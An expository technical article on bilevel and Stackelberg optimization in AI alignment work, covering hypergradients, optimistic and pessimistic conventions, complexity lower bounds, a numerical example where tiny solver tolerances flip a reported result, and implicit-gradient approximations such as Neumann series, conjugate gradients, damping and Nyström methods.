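# Bilevel and Stackelberg Problems in AI Alignment and the Cost of Solving Them Approximately

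## Leader-follower problems and where safety work uses them

Bilevel optimization is the study of optimization problems that have another optimization problem nested inside them. One optimizer, the leader, makes a choice. A second optimizer, the follower, observes that choice and solves its own problem. The leader's result depends on the follower's solution, so the leader has to choose with that response in mind. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game.

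Much AI safety work has this leader-follower structure. A team that designs a reward for a language model has to anticipate what the model will learn from it, and a team that hardens a model against misuse has to anticipate the attacker. The follower is usually a neural network in training or a search for an attack. At the scale of modern models nobody runs either to its optimum, so the leader tunes its choice against an approximation. The quality of that approximation matters most for safety guarantees that harm stays below a stated level for every follower in a stated class. If the approximation is poor, the guarantee may fail without anyone noticing.

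### From duopoly to nested optimization

The leader-follower idea comes from the economics of duopoly, a market with two sellers, and goes back to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 German book *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (English translation 2010). *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) recounts how Stackelberg took Augustin Cournot's earlier model, in which two firms choose their quantities simultaneously, and made the firms move in sequence.

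The order of moves can change what each firm earns. Suppose the price of a good is 12 minus the total quantity two firms produce, and production costs nothing. If both firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm instead chooses a quantity q first, its rival's best reply is (12 − q)/2. The first firm's profit is then q(12 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 6. The rival produces 3, the price is 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. The leader gets this advantage only because it cannot change its choice later. With the rival's output fixed at 3, the leader would earn more by cutting its own output to 4.5, and a rival that expected this cut would produce more than 3.

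Mathematicians took up the formulation much later. Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues, in *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization*, trace its first use there to a 1973 paper by Bracken and McGill on the cheapest mix of weapons for a military purpose. In symbols, a bilevel problem reads:

minimize f(x, y) over x, subject to y ∈ S(x),

where S(x) is the set of all y that minimize g(x, y).

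Here x is the leader's choice, y is the follower's, f is the leader's loss and g is the follower's. One constraint on the leader's problem is that y must solve the follower's optimization problem, which makes the leader's problem hard in the worst case even when f and g are both linear.

If the follower has exactly one best answer for each x, call it y*(x), the leader's problem collapses to a function of x alone:

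F(x) = f(x, y*(x)).

F(x) is the leader's true loss after the follower has fully responded. Researchers usually call F the hyper-objective. Evaluating it at a single x requires solving the follower's problem completely. If the follower is a large model in training, this takes a complete training run for every value of x the leader tries.

### The running example

The following problem is small enough to solve by hand, and it contains the difficulty that matters for safety. The follower chooses two numbers, y1 and y2, to minimize

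g(x, y) = ½(y1 − x)² + ½·0.01(y2 − x)²,

starting from y1 = y2 = 0. The leader chooses x to minimize

f(x, y) = ½(y1 − 1)² + 1.5(y2 + 1)².

The follower can be read as a model in training, with y1 as a task skill it learns quickly and y2 as a safety behaviour it learns slowly. The leader's objective is to bring the skill to 1 and the safety behaviour to −1, with three times as much weight on safety. The leader controls only x, and training moves both y1 and y2 toward x.

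The follower's loss is a sum of two squares, which are both zero only when y1 = y2 = x, so this is the follower's unique best answer. The factor 0.01 doesn't change that answer, only how long the follower takes to reach it. Under gradient descent with a step size of 1, y1 reaches x in one step, while y2 closes 1% of its remaining gap per step and needs about 69 steps to get halfway.

Substituting the follower's answer into the leader's loss gives the true cost:

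F(x) = ½(x − 1)² + 1.5(x + 1)².

Its derivative is (x − 1) + 3(x + 1) = 4x + 2, which is zero at the exact solution, x = −0.5. The true cost there is ½(−1.5)² + 1.5(0.5)² = 1.125 + 0.375 = 1.5. Most of this is task skill that the leader gives up to keep the model fairly safe. A leader who cared only about skill would set x = 1, where the true cost is 6, all of it from lost safety.

### The hypergradient

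Nobody can write down F for a neural network the way one can for two squares, so the leader has to feel its way downhill. The slope it needs is the hypergradient, the derivative of the true cost with respect to x. A change in x can affect the leader's loss directly, and it can also affect it by moving the follower. The hypergradient counts both effects:

∇F(x) = ∇ₓf + (dy*/dx)ᵀ ∇ᵧf.

The awkward term is dy*/dx, the rate at which the follower's best answer shifts when the leader moves. The derivation in *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026) rests on the fact that at its optimum the follower's own slope is zero and has to stay zero as x changes. Differentiating that condition yields

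dy*/dx = −(∇²ᵧᵧ g)⁻¹ ∇²ᵧₓ g,

where ∇²ᵧᵧ g, the Hessian, is the matrix of the follower's curvatures and ∇²ᵧₓ g records how its slope changes with x. A hypergradient obtained this way is an implicit gradient. It requires the follower's final answer but no replay of the training that led there.

In the running example, x does not appear in f, so its direct effect is zero and the whole gradient comes through the follower's response. The curvatures are 1 and 0.01, the mixed derivatives are −1 and −0.01, and the formula gives dy*/dx = (1, 1). Multiplying these components by the leader's slopes, x − 1 and 3(x + 1), and adding the results recovers 4x + 2. The second component is 0.01 divided by 0.01, and a method that skipped this division or did it badly would make the safety behaviour appear hardly to respond to x.

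### What moving first changes

A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best choice given that the follower responds optimally, together with that response. In the better-known Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the difference with a game in which player 1 picks Up or Down and player 2 picks Left or Right. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are (1, 1) for Up-Left, (3, 0) for Up-Right, (0, 0) for Down-Left and (2, 1) for Down-Right. Up is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so with simultaneous moves player 2 picks Left and each gets 1. If player 1 can commit to Down in advance, player 2 prefers Right and player 1 gets 2. If player 1 instead commits to picking Down with probability slightly above one half, player 2 still prefers Right and player 1's expected payoff is close to 2.5.

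Being able to commit to a lottery of this kind never hurts the leader in two-player games with finitely many moves. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games (2016)* cites a theorem of von Stengel and Zamir that the leader's lowest equilibrium payoff with commitment is at least its lowest Nash payoff without it, and that its highest is at least its highest Nash payoff.

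In the running example, the leader's loss does not contain x, so the leader gains nothing by changing x while y is held fixed. Every value of x, paired with y1 = y2 = x, is therefore a Nash equilibrium, including x = 1, where the loss is 6. Only x = −0.5 is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Hyperparameter selection often has the same feature, since a validation loss usually depends on the training settings only through the model they produce. In such cases, a leader that ignores the follower's response gets a gradient of zero.

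One special case behaves more kindly. In a minimax problem the follower maximizes exactly what the leader minimizes, so g = −f and the leader faces

minimize φ(x), where φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

For finite games of this type in which players may randomize, Conitzer notes, Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide. They need not coincide for neural networks, because the order of moves can matter when the loss is not convex for the leader and concave for the follower. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives f = sin(x + y) as an example. Whoever moves second can set the sum to anything, so the value is 1 when the maximizer goes second and −1 when the minimizer does, and no Nash equilibrium exists without randomization. A Stackelberg solution always exists if f is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded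 sets. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) adds a local result for minimax problems. Every stable Nash point that meets the paper's smoothness and curvature conditions is also a Stackelberg point, but some Stackelberg points are not Nash points. Someone who trains a robust classifier therefore wants the Stackelberg solution, because the attacker moves second.

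### Followers with several best answers

The definition of true cost assumed a single best answer. When the follower has several, the leader's problem is ambiguous until someone says which one the follower will pick. Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization*, set out the two standard conventions. The optimistic solution is the leader's best choice if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour:

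minimize over x the minimum of f(x, y) over y ∈ S(x).

The pessimistic solution replaces the inner minimum with a maximum, so that ties go against the leader.

This matters in practice for neural networks because their training losses tend to have connected surfaces of minima. Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Select-then-differentiate* that two models with nearly identical training loss can perform very differently on validation data. They adopt the optimistic convention and look for the best of the tied models. That is reasonable for someone who can keep the model they select, but it is a poor basis for a guarantee, which has to hold for whichever answer the follower reaches.

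The optimistic and pessimistic conventions can give very different costs. If the 0.01 in the running example is changed to 0 and y2 is restricted to the range from −1 to 1, training has no effect on the safety behaviour, and every permitted y2 is equally good for the follower. The leader sets x = 1 under both conventions, but the optimistic cost is 0 and the pessimistic cost is 6.

Near-ties cause a similar problem. With the original 0.01, a follower whose y2 is off by a full unit is only 0.005 short of its optimal objective value. At x = −0.5, such a follower could choose y2 = 0.5 and leave the leader with a loss of 4.5 instead of the true 1.5. *Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (2019) considers followers that accept any near-optimal solution, and ensures that the leader's constraints hold for every such solution.

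### Five uses in safety work

In hyperparameter selection, the leader picks training settings and the follower trains a model under them. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) lists this among the standard bilevel applications. Data reweighting has the same form, except that the leader picks weights on the training data. Masiha and colleagues name safe fine-tuning and preference alignment among the recent bilevel applications to language models. Adversarial training is the standard minimax case, and Jin and colleagues describe it as a first player who picks a classifier and a second who picks the noise that undermines it. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a model to expose its weaknesses. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game already used for airport and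 coast guard patrols, in which a defender commits to a protection plan and an attacker studies it before striking. For reward learning, the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers several leader-follower versions of learning from human preferences.

| Use | Leader's choice | What the leader optimizes | Follower's choice | What the follower optimizes |
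|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | Parameters of a reward model | Agreement between the resulting policy's behaviour and human judgments | The policy, meaning the model that acts | Maximizes the learned reward |
| Adversarial training | Weights of a classifier | Minimizes loss on altered inputs | An alteration of each input, within a set limit | Maximizes the same loss |
| Data reweighting | Weights on training examples or sources | Minimizes loss on trusted validation data | Weights of the model | Minimizes the reweighted training loss |
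| Red-teaming games | A defended model or an auditing plan | Minimizes harm from attacks | Attack prompts, or the target to strike | Maximizes the attacker's gain |
| Hyperparameter selection | Settings such as regularization strength | Minimizes validation loss | Weights of the model | Minimizes training loss |

The table shows the usual assignments, but these are modelling decisions, and some researchers choose differently. Cai and colleagues describe a method for learning from preferences in which the language model leads and the reward model follows. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), both players are policies, and the follower sees the leader's answer to a prompt before trying to improve on it, whereas a standard Stackelberg follower sees only the leader's strategy. Red-teaming is the least settled case. Cai and colleagues classify most attacker-defender training as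 simultaneous play, which suggests looking for a Nash equilibrium, while Kim and colleagues insist that the defender commits first. Red-teaming is also a minimax problem only if the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, which isn't true of an attacker who wants one particular secret.

### Three kinds of error

At scale, practitioners replace the exact solution with approximations that need fewer computing resources. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) notes that differentiating through the follower's entire training run takes a lot of memory, so one common shortcut is truncation, which means stopping the follower's training early or differentiating through only its last few steps. Another is to use an implicit gradient with an approximate inverse of the Hessian. A third is to merge the two levels into one problem and add a penalty term for follower answers that fall short of optimal,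 with a weight called the penalty parameter.

These shortcuts can introduce two kinds of error. Inner error is the distance between the follower's computed answer ŷ and its optimal answer y*(x). Gradient error is the distance between the computed hypergradient and the exact one. Inner error usually produces gradient error, since the derivatives in the formula are then evaluated at the wrong point. But even when the follower's answer is optimal, differentiating through only the last few steps can give the wrong hypergradient.

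Model error is the mismatch between the modeled follower and the real one, and no amount of computation removes it. Beck and colleagues give an example in which the follower picks a quantity y between 0 and 2.5, and its cost per unit is uncertain and may be negative. A follower who must decide before learning the cost plays safe with y = 0, and the leader's best choice is then x = 1. If the follower instead learns the cost first, it chooses y = 2.5 whenever that cost is negative, and x = 1 then violates one of the leader's constraints. This happens even though the leader solved its problem exactly, with no inner error or gradient error, because it wrongly assumed that the follower would decide before learning the cost.

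An inaccurate modeling assumption can also be a cautious one. Kim and colleagues assume that attackers see a defender's whole auditing plan. They concede that this rarely happens, but adopt the assumption as a conservative design principle, because a plan that works against an informed attacker will probably also work against one who knows less.

### Which way the error points

In a general bilevel problem, error in solving the inner problem can make the leader's loss look lower or higher than it is. In the running example, suppose y1 is fully trained but y2 is still at its starting value of 0. At x = 1, the leader would measure a loss of 1.5 when the true loss is 6. At x = −0.5, it would measure 2.625 when the true loss is 1.5.

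Minimax problems are different, because there the error has a fixed direction. Whatever point ŷ an attack finds,

f(x, ŷ) ≤ φ(x),

since φ(x) is the maximum over all the points the attacker may choose and ŷ is one of them. An under-solved adversarial follower can therefore never overstate the worst case. Unless it happens to hit a maximum, it understates it. The inequality needs only that ŷ respects the attacker's limits and that one measures the same loss f on both sides. It holds for any model and any attack algorithm.

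The leader's optimization then makes matters worse. Suppose defence A has a true worst-case loss of 5 and a weak attack finds 4, while defence B has a true worst-case loss of 9 and the same attack finds 1. A leader who trusts the attack picks B, reports a loss of 1 and faces a loss of 9. More generally, if x̂ is the defence with the lowest loss under a weak attack, its reported loss is at most the lowest achievable worst-case loss, and its true worst-case loss is at least that. The search for a good defence will tend to favour defences on which the attack is weak, whether or not they are safer.

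Even a strong attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case harm φ(x), while a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. Running the attack for longer and keeping its best result can only raise the reported figure toward φ(x), and without a separate upper bound, nobody can tell how far below φ(x) it still is.

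## What worst-case theory says about small errors in the follower's answer

Solvers almost never return exact answers. This is usually tolerable in single-level optimization, because slightly relaxing a constraint in a well-behaved problem changes the best achievable value only slightly. The same is not true in general when a leader relies on a follower's approximate answer. Many followers cannot compute exact answers, and in one small bilevel problem, an error below the usual software tolerance gives a reported result of 102 when the true result is −98.

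### How hard the exact problem is

*On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (Beck, Bienstock and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1992 result by Hansen, Jaumard and Savard that bilevel problems are strongly NP-hard even when all objectives and constraints are linear. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Few researchers expect such a method to exist. A problem is strongly NP-hard if it stays hard even when all the numbers in the input are small.

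Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2020) point out in *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* that linear bilevel problems are in NP. To check a proposed solution, one fixes the leader's choice, solves the follower's linear problem, which is easy, and compares the result with the follower's proposed answer. If the follower's problem is hard, this check is hard too, and the bilevel problem generally belongs to a higher class, Σ₂ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some quickly checkable condition holds?"

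One such question is whether a given range of totals contains one that no subset of a given list of whole numbers adds up to. The leader names a total, and the follower looks for a subset that adds up to it. Even when the leader names a right total, there is no known quick way to confirm that every subset misses it. In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025) translate this question into a bilevel problem whose two objectives are polynomials of degree at most five and whose follower picks numbers between 0 and 1. Even bilevel problems this simple are therefore Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

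Bomze, Horländer and Schmidt, in *Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Quadratic Lower-Level Problems*, prove the same for a follower with linear constraints and a nonconvex quadratic objective, if the leader's variables that enter the follower's problem are integers. They also examine a common shortcut, which requires only that the follower's answer satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the constrained version of "the slope is zero". Every optimal answer in their problem satisfies these conditions, but some poor ones may too. Similarly, training a model until its gradient is nearly zero does not establish that it is optimal. Under the shortcut, the leader optimizes over too many possible responses, so the minimum objective value it computes is at or below the true minimum. Bomze and colleagues therefore use that value only as a lower bound. They get an upper bound by solving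 the follower's problem globally, and stop when the two bounds meet.

### Smooth objectives with a broken true cost

Bolte and colleagues prove that the true cost F can be discontinuous even when the objectives f and g are infinitely differentiable and the follower controls only three unconstrained numbers. Under these conditions, F can be any lower semicontinuous function with a closed domain. Such a function may jump, as long as its value at the jump is not above the values the function approaches from nearby.

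F can jump even in a simple problem where the follower picks y between 0 and 1 to minimize −xy and the leader's loss is y. The follower picks 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive, so F jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes zero. The slope of F is zero on both sides, so a leader who follows gradients can't detect the jump from them. At x = 0.001, the follower prefers y = 1 by a margin of only 0.001, so a solver with that tolerance could return either answer.

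The follower's objective in this example is linear in y and therefore convex, so convexity alone doesn't help much. Bolte and colleagues show that convex followers can still generate every piecewise polynomial F, with any number of jumps. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) notes that F may then have no stationary points, which leaves a gradient method with nothing to converge to. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (2023) constructs a problem with a strictly convex follower, which has at most one best answer, where the broad family of "zero-respecting" methods never leaves its starting point. These methods change a coordinate only after some gradient has had a nonzero entry there.

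### The cost of a well-behaved follower

Under standard smoothness assumptions, these pathologies disappear if the follower's objective is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature in every direction stays above a fixed positive number. F then has a gradient everywhere, and the remaining obstacle is running time. Running time depends on the condition number κ, the objective's largest curvature divided by its smallest, which is 100 in the running example. Theorists measure it by counting how many gradients of f and g a method must evaluate before it finds a point where the hypergradient has length at most ε.

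Lower bounds on the number of gradient evaluations come from problems built as chains. *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (Ji, 2026) gives a readable version. All variables start at zero, and each gradient evaluation can reveal at most one new coordinate. Ji places a block of n follower coordinates between each leader coordinate and the next, where n grows like √κ, and the whole block must be revealed before the next leader coordinate can be. The follower's response also amplifies the leader's moves by a factor of about n. This lets Ji shrink each link without making the hypergradient small, so the chain can have about n²/ε² links. Since each link takes about n evaluations, the lower bound grows like n³/ε², or κ^1.5/ε².

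*On the Condition Number Dependency in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Ji and Zhang, 2025) has since raised this lower bound to κ^2.5/ε². Existing methods match it up to logarithmic factors when the follower's objective is quadratic. For noisy gradients, *An Ω(κ_y⁸ε⁻⁶) Lower Bound for Stochastic NC-SC Bilevel Optimization with First-order Oracles* (Gu, Wu and Yang, 2026) proves a lower bound of κ⁸/ε⁶ once noise dominates. This bound applies to every randomized method that uses only noisy gradients, including methods that are not zero-respecting.

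| Gradients | Minimax, best known method | Bilevel, proven minimum | Bilevel, best known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | √κ/ε² | κ^2.5/ε² (Chen and colleagues) | κ^3.5/ε² |
| Noisy | κ/ε⁴ | κ⁸/ε⁶ (Gu and colleagues) | κ¹¹/ε⁶ |

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. Except for the exact minimax entry, the figures for known methods use a broader condition number that is at least as large as κ.

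At κ = 100, κ^2.5 is 100,000 and √κ is 10, so the exact-gradient bounds differ by a factor of 10,000. This gap applies to the hardest problems in the class, not to the running example, which is simple enough to solve by hand. Large models train on noisy gradients, so the second row fits them better. In that row, halving ε multiplies the work by 16 in a minimax problem and by 64 in a hard bilevel one. Methods that can also multiply vectors by the follower's Hessian recover the ε⁻⁴ rate under stronger assumptions, but each such product takes more computation than a gradient.

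Ji (2021) had already proved, in *Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning*, that bilevel problems are harder than minimax problems when the true objective is convex. The newer bounds show that a large gap remains without that convexity.

### A tiny error with a large effect

For continuous nonconvex problems, global solvers are guaranteed to finish only if they may violate the nonlinear constraints by some positive tolerance. Beck and colleagues built a problem to show what this can do to a leader. Here it is with six variables in its central chain (n = 6). The leader picks x1 between 1 and 100 and x2 between 1 and 2, and wants to maximize

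x1 − 2y7 + y8.

The follower picks y1 to y8 to maximize

y1 − y6(x1 + x2 − y7 − y8),

subject to these constraints:

- y1 + y6 = ½
- y1² ≤ y2, y2² ≤ y3, y3² ≤ y4, y4² ≤ y5 and y5² ≤ y6
- y1 to y6 are at least 0, y7 lies between 0 and x1, and y8 lies between −x2 and x2.

With exact arithmetic, y6 can't be zero. If it were, the last inequality would force y5 to be zero, the one before it would force y4 to be zero, and so on down to y1. Then y1 + y6 would be 0 instead of ½. So y6 is positive, and the follower loses something whenever the bracket in its objective is positive. The follower therefore makes the bracket zero by setting y7 = x1 and y8 = x2. This leaves the leader with x1 − 2x1 + x2 = x2 − x1, which reaches its maximum of 1 at (1, 2).

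y6 is positive but tiny. The follower maximizes y1, which puts it just under ½. Repeated squaring then gives about 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0039 and 0.000015 for y2 to y5, and about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for y6.

A solver that accepts violations of up to 10⁻⁸ in the squared constraints can set y1 = ½ and y6 = 0, which breaks only the last inequality, by 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bracket is now multiplied by zero, so y7 and y8 no longer affect the follower's objective. An optimistic solver breaks this tie in the leader's favour with y7 = 0 and y8 = x2. The leader's value then appears to be x1 + x2, so the solver returns (100, 2) and reports 102. The follower's exact response to that choice is y7 = 100 and y8 = 2, which gives the leader 100 − 200 + 2 = −98.

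The exact follower prefers y7 = 100 to y7 = 0, but it gains only 100 × 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸, by moving from 0 to 100, while the leader loses 200.

Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻¹⁰ fixes this instance, because the solver can no longer set y6 to zero. But each variable added to the chain squares the violation that the solver has to detect. The violation is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for n = 7 and 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for n = 8, far below the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic near 1. No single tolerance is small enough for the whole family, although some tolerance works for each problem in it. The size of the resulting error doesn't depend on the tolerance. If x1 may go up to 1,000,000, the solver reports 1,000,002.

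The problem looks well behaved. At n = 6 the follower has 8 variables and 16 constraints, and all the constraint coefficients are 1. The follower's feasible set is convex and bounded, and the follower's and leader's problems each have a unique exact solution.

The example depends on nonlinear constraints in the follower's problem, because the squaring is what makes y6 so small. For linear bilevel problems, Beck and colleagues prove that a nearly feasible answer lies close to an exactly feasible one, provided the solver also returns a nearly correct solution of the follower's dual problem. The distance between the two points is at most a constant times the tolerance, and the difference in the leader's value is similarly bounded. However, the constant can be very large, even though it can be written in a reasonable number of digits, and the nearby feasible point may not be the best one. When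 the paper appeared, it was not known whether the same failure can occur when the follower's problem is convex but nonlinear.

Beck and colleagues advise checking solutions after the fact. Repeating the computation isn't enough, because with the leader's choice fixed at (100, 2) and the same tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the follower is still indifferent about y7 and y8, and the leader's value could be anywhere from −102 to 102. A useful check would compute both ends of that range.

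### Guarding against every near-optimal answer

A leader can build the low end of the range into its decision from the start. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019), in *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, define the near-optimal set Z(x; δ) as all the follower's permitted answers whose objective value is within δ of the best. In the weaker form of their method, the leader's constraints must hold for every answer in this set. In the stronger form, the leader also minimizes its worst loss over the set:

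minimize over x the maximum of f(x, y) over y ∈ Z(x; δ).

Setting δ = 0 gives the pessimistic solution. The minimum objective value stays the same or rises from the ordinary optimistic problem to the weaker form, and again from the weaker form to the stronger one.

The paper illustrates the weaker form with a leader who minimizes x, subject to x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 − x/10. The follower maximizes y, which can be at most 1 + x/10. With an exact follower, the leader picks x = 0 and gets y = 1, which just meets the constraint on y. If the follower may fall short by 0.1, it could return y = 0.9 at x = 0 and break that constraint. The leader then has to raise x to 0.5, where the lowest y the follower could return is 0.95, exactly the minimum required.

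The running example shows the cost of the stronger form. With y1 fully trained and δ = 0.005, y2 can again miss x by up to one unit, and the worst loss is

½(x − 1)² + 1.5(|x + 1| + 1)²,

which is lowest at x = −1, where it equals 3.5, against 4.5 at the ordinary solution. The guarded leader gives up something if the follower turns out to be exact, since the true cost at x = −1 is 2 and not 1.5. In Beck and colleagues' problem, a leader who assumes the worst tie-break picks (1, 1) and is promised −2. The exact follower then gives it 0, which is one less than the optimum and 98 more than the optimistic solver's choice delivers.

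The guarded problem can also be harder to solve. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies games with finitely many moves, where the leader commits to a lottery over moves. An ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium of such a game is easy to compute. Approximating the version that guards against every reply within δ of optimal is NP-hard if the running time must grow only polynomially with both the size of the game and the accuracy. The paper also gives an approximation method whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

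They also bound the leader's loss from guarding when, for each of the follower's moves, the leader has some lottery that makes that move the follower's best by a clear margin. For small δ, the guarded payoff falls below the ordinary equilibrium payoff by at most a constant times δ. An unguarded leader has no such guarantee, because a slightly suboptimal reply can be a completely different move.

For more general problems, Besançon and colleagues showed in 2020 that adding the guard often leaves the problem in the same complexity class. Their main condition is that the follower's problem gets no harder when one adds a constraint and replaces its objective with the leader's. This condition can fail even when the follower's problem is convex. If the leader's loss is convex and curved in y, finding the worst near-optimal answer means maximizing a convex function over a convex set, which is NP-hard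 in general. The leader's loss in the running example has this shape, and the maximization is easy there only because the follower has just two variables.

### What carries over to neural networks

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) gives hardness results for neural network classifiers built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Deciding whether a small change to an input can alter the classifier's answer is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Deciding whether the classifier is robust, meaning that no such change exists, is coNP-complete. A successful attack is a short proof that the classifier is fragile, but nobody knows of a kind of short proof that can establish robustness for every robust network. Fast attacks do exist for some restricted classifiers and input distributions.

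These results don't show that a typical trained network is a hard case. Theorists build the hard instances by hand, and nobody has found Beck and colleagues' squaring chain in a language model. The lower bounds on gradient evaluations assume that the follower's loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for a deep network in training. Some methods are also guaranteed to converge when the follower's loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, as some nonconvex losses do. This condition requires the loss to be steep wherever it is well above its minimum.

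Contrived examples are harder to ignore for a safety guarantee than for average performance, because a guarantee must hold for every follower in its class. These examples show that a guarantee covering all smooth followers solved to within 10⁻⁸ is false. The guarantee has to rest on a more specific property of the follower, such as strong convexity, which yields error bounds proportional to the inner error. For an individual network, a verifier can sometimes compute a bound directly.

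Minimax problems avoid part of the difficulty, because an attack within δ of the best one understates the worst-case loss by at most δ. This rules out cases like Beck and colleagues' example, where a follower's answer that is 2 × 10⁻⁸ short of optimal moves the leader's result by 200. One still has to prove that the attack is within δ of the best one, which for ReLU classifiers in general involves the coNP-complete problem of ruling out every stronger attack.

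## Theory of implicit gradients and truncated inner training

An implicit gradient is exact only if the follower has finished training and the leader has inverted the Hessian exactly, and neither happens at scale. For strongly convex followers, theorists have bounded the gradient error that each approximation causes. These bounds loosen quickly as the follower's curvature falls, and they cover only the leader's gradient, not its reported loss.

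### The implicit gradient

The formula given earlier for the follower's response, dy*/dx = −H⁻¹ ∇²ᵧₓ g with H = ∇²ᵧᵧ g, comes from differentiating the condition ∇ᵧg(x, y*(x)) = 0. The leader's choice enters that condition directly and also through y*(x), and by the chain rule the two effects must cancel:

∇²ᵧₓ g + H · (dy*/dx) = 0.

Strong convexity guarantees that H is invertible, and multiplying by H⁻¹ gives the formula. In *Approximation Methods for Bilevel Programming*, Ghadimi and Wang (2018) used this formula to build the first bilevel method with a proven bound on its running time.

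The matrix dy*/dx has an entry for every pair of a follower variable and a leader variable, which is far too many for a large model. The leader needs only its product with ∇ᵧf, and can get that by solving one linear system:

∇F(x) = ∇ₓf − (∇²ᵧₓ g)ᵀ v, where H v = ∇ᵧf.

Each entry of the vector v corresponds to one follower variable and measures how much the leader's loss would change if the follower's objective were tilted slightly along that variable. In the running example, v = (x − 1, 300(x + 1)), which equals (−1.5, 150) at the exact solution x = −0.5. The safety entry is large because y2 has a curvature of only 0.01, so a small tilt moves it far. The mixed derivatives weight the two entries by 1 and 0.01, so the hypergradient is −1.5 + 1.5 = 0. A method that underestimates the second entry at this point gets a negative hypergradient, so gradient descent raises x, which increases skill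 and reduces safety.

### Solving the linear system

Nobody forms H for a large network. Iterative solvers only need to multiply H by given vectors, and automatic differentiation can do each multiplication with the compute of a few gradients. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (2020) analyses this approach with t steps for the follower's training and k steps for the linear system. The leader can choose t and k separately, trading accuracy against time in each, and the follower can use any training algorithm.

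The simplest solver is the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series:

H⁻¹ ≈ γ [I + (I − γH) + (I − γH)² + … + (I − γH)^(K−1)].

The series converges if the step size γ is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. In a direction with curvature h, the first K terms recover a fraction 1 − (1 − γh)^K of the true inverse. With γ = 1 and K = 10, they recover all of the inverse for the skill in the running example and 9.6% of it for the safety behaviour.

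The conjugate gradient method, a classical solver, uses the results of earlier steps to choose each new one. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) compares it with the Neumann series. The error falls like (1 − 1/κ)^K for the Neumann series and like (1 − 1/√κ)^K for conjugate gradients, where κ is again the largest curvature divided by the smallest. At κ = 100, reducing the error tenfold takes about 230 Neumann terms or 22 conjugate gradient steps. In the running example, the conjugate gradient method finishes in two steps because H has only two distinct curvatures.

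That speed depends on H being positive definite and reasonably well conditioned. Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, solved such systems for 100 small neural networks. The average error of conjugate gradients fell outside the middle half of the errors, which suggests that a few very large errors dominated the average. They applied their work to reinforcement learning, with a policy as the leader and a network that estimates the policy's future reward as the follower. They attribute the instability of earlier attempts at this to conjugate gradients.

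The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + αI for some positive α. This is equivalent to adding a penalty of α/2 times the squared distance between the follower's new answer and its current one. In a direction with curvature h, the inverse becomes 1/(h + α) instead of 1/h. Damping therefore nearly removes the contribution of directions with curvature well below α, while barely changing that of directions with curvature well above it. With α = 0.1 in the running example, the leader settles at x ≈ 0.54, where the true cost is 3.66 instead of 1.5. The choice of damping therefore matters for safety whenever the model learns the relevant behaviour slowly.

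The damping α can be large in practice. Prakash and colleagues set it to 50, and cite two earlier bilevel methods with conjugate gradients that used 500 and 10,000. When α far exceeds the largest curvature, the damped inverse is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and the curvature information is lost. They also recount an earlier finding that the identity matrix performed as well as conjugate gradients, which is as much evidence against conjugate gradients on those problems as it is for the identity. In the running example, using the identity leaves the leader at x ≈ 0.94, where the true cost is 5.66.

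The Nyström method instead samples q columns of H, uses them to build a rank-q approximation of H, adds αI, and inverts the result exactly. This requires inverting only a q-by-q matrix, so the computation cannot diverge. On every control task Prakash and colleagues tried, the Nyström version earned at least as much reward as the conjugate gradient version.

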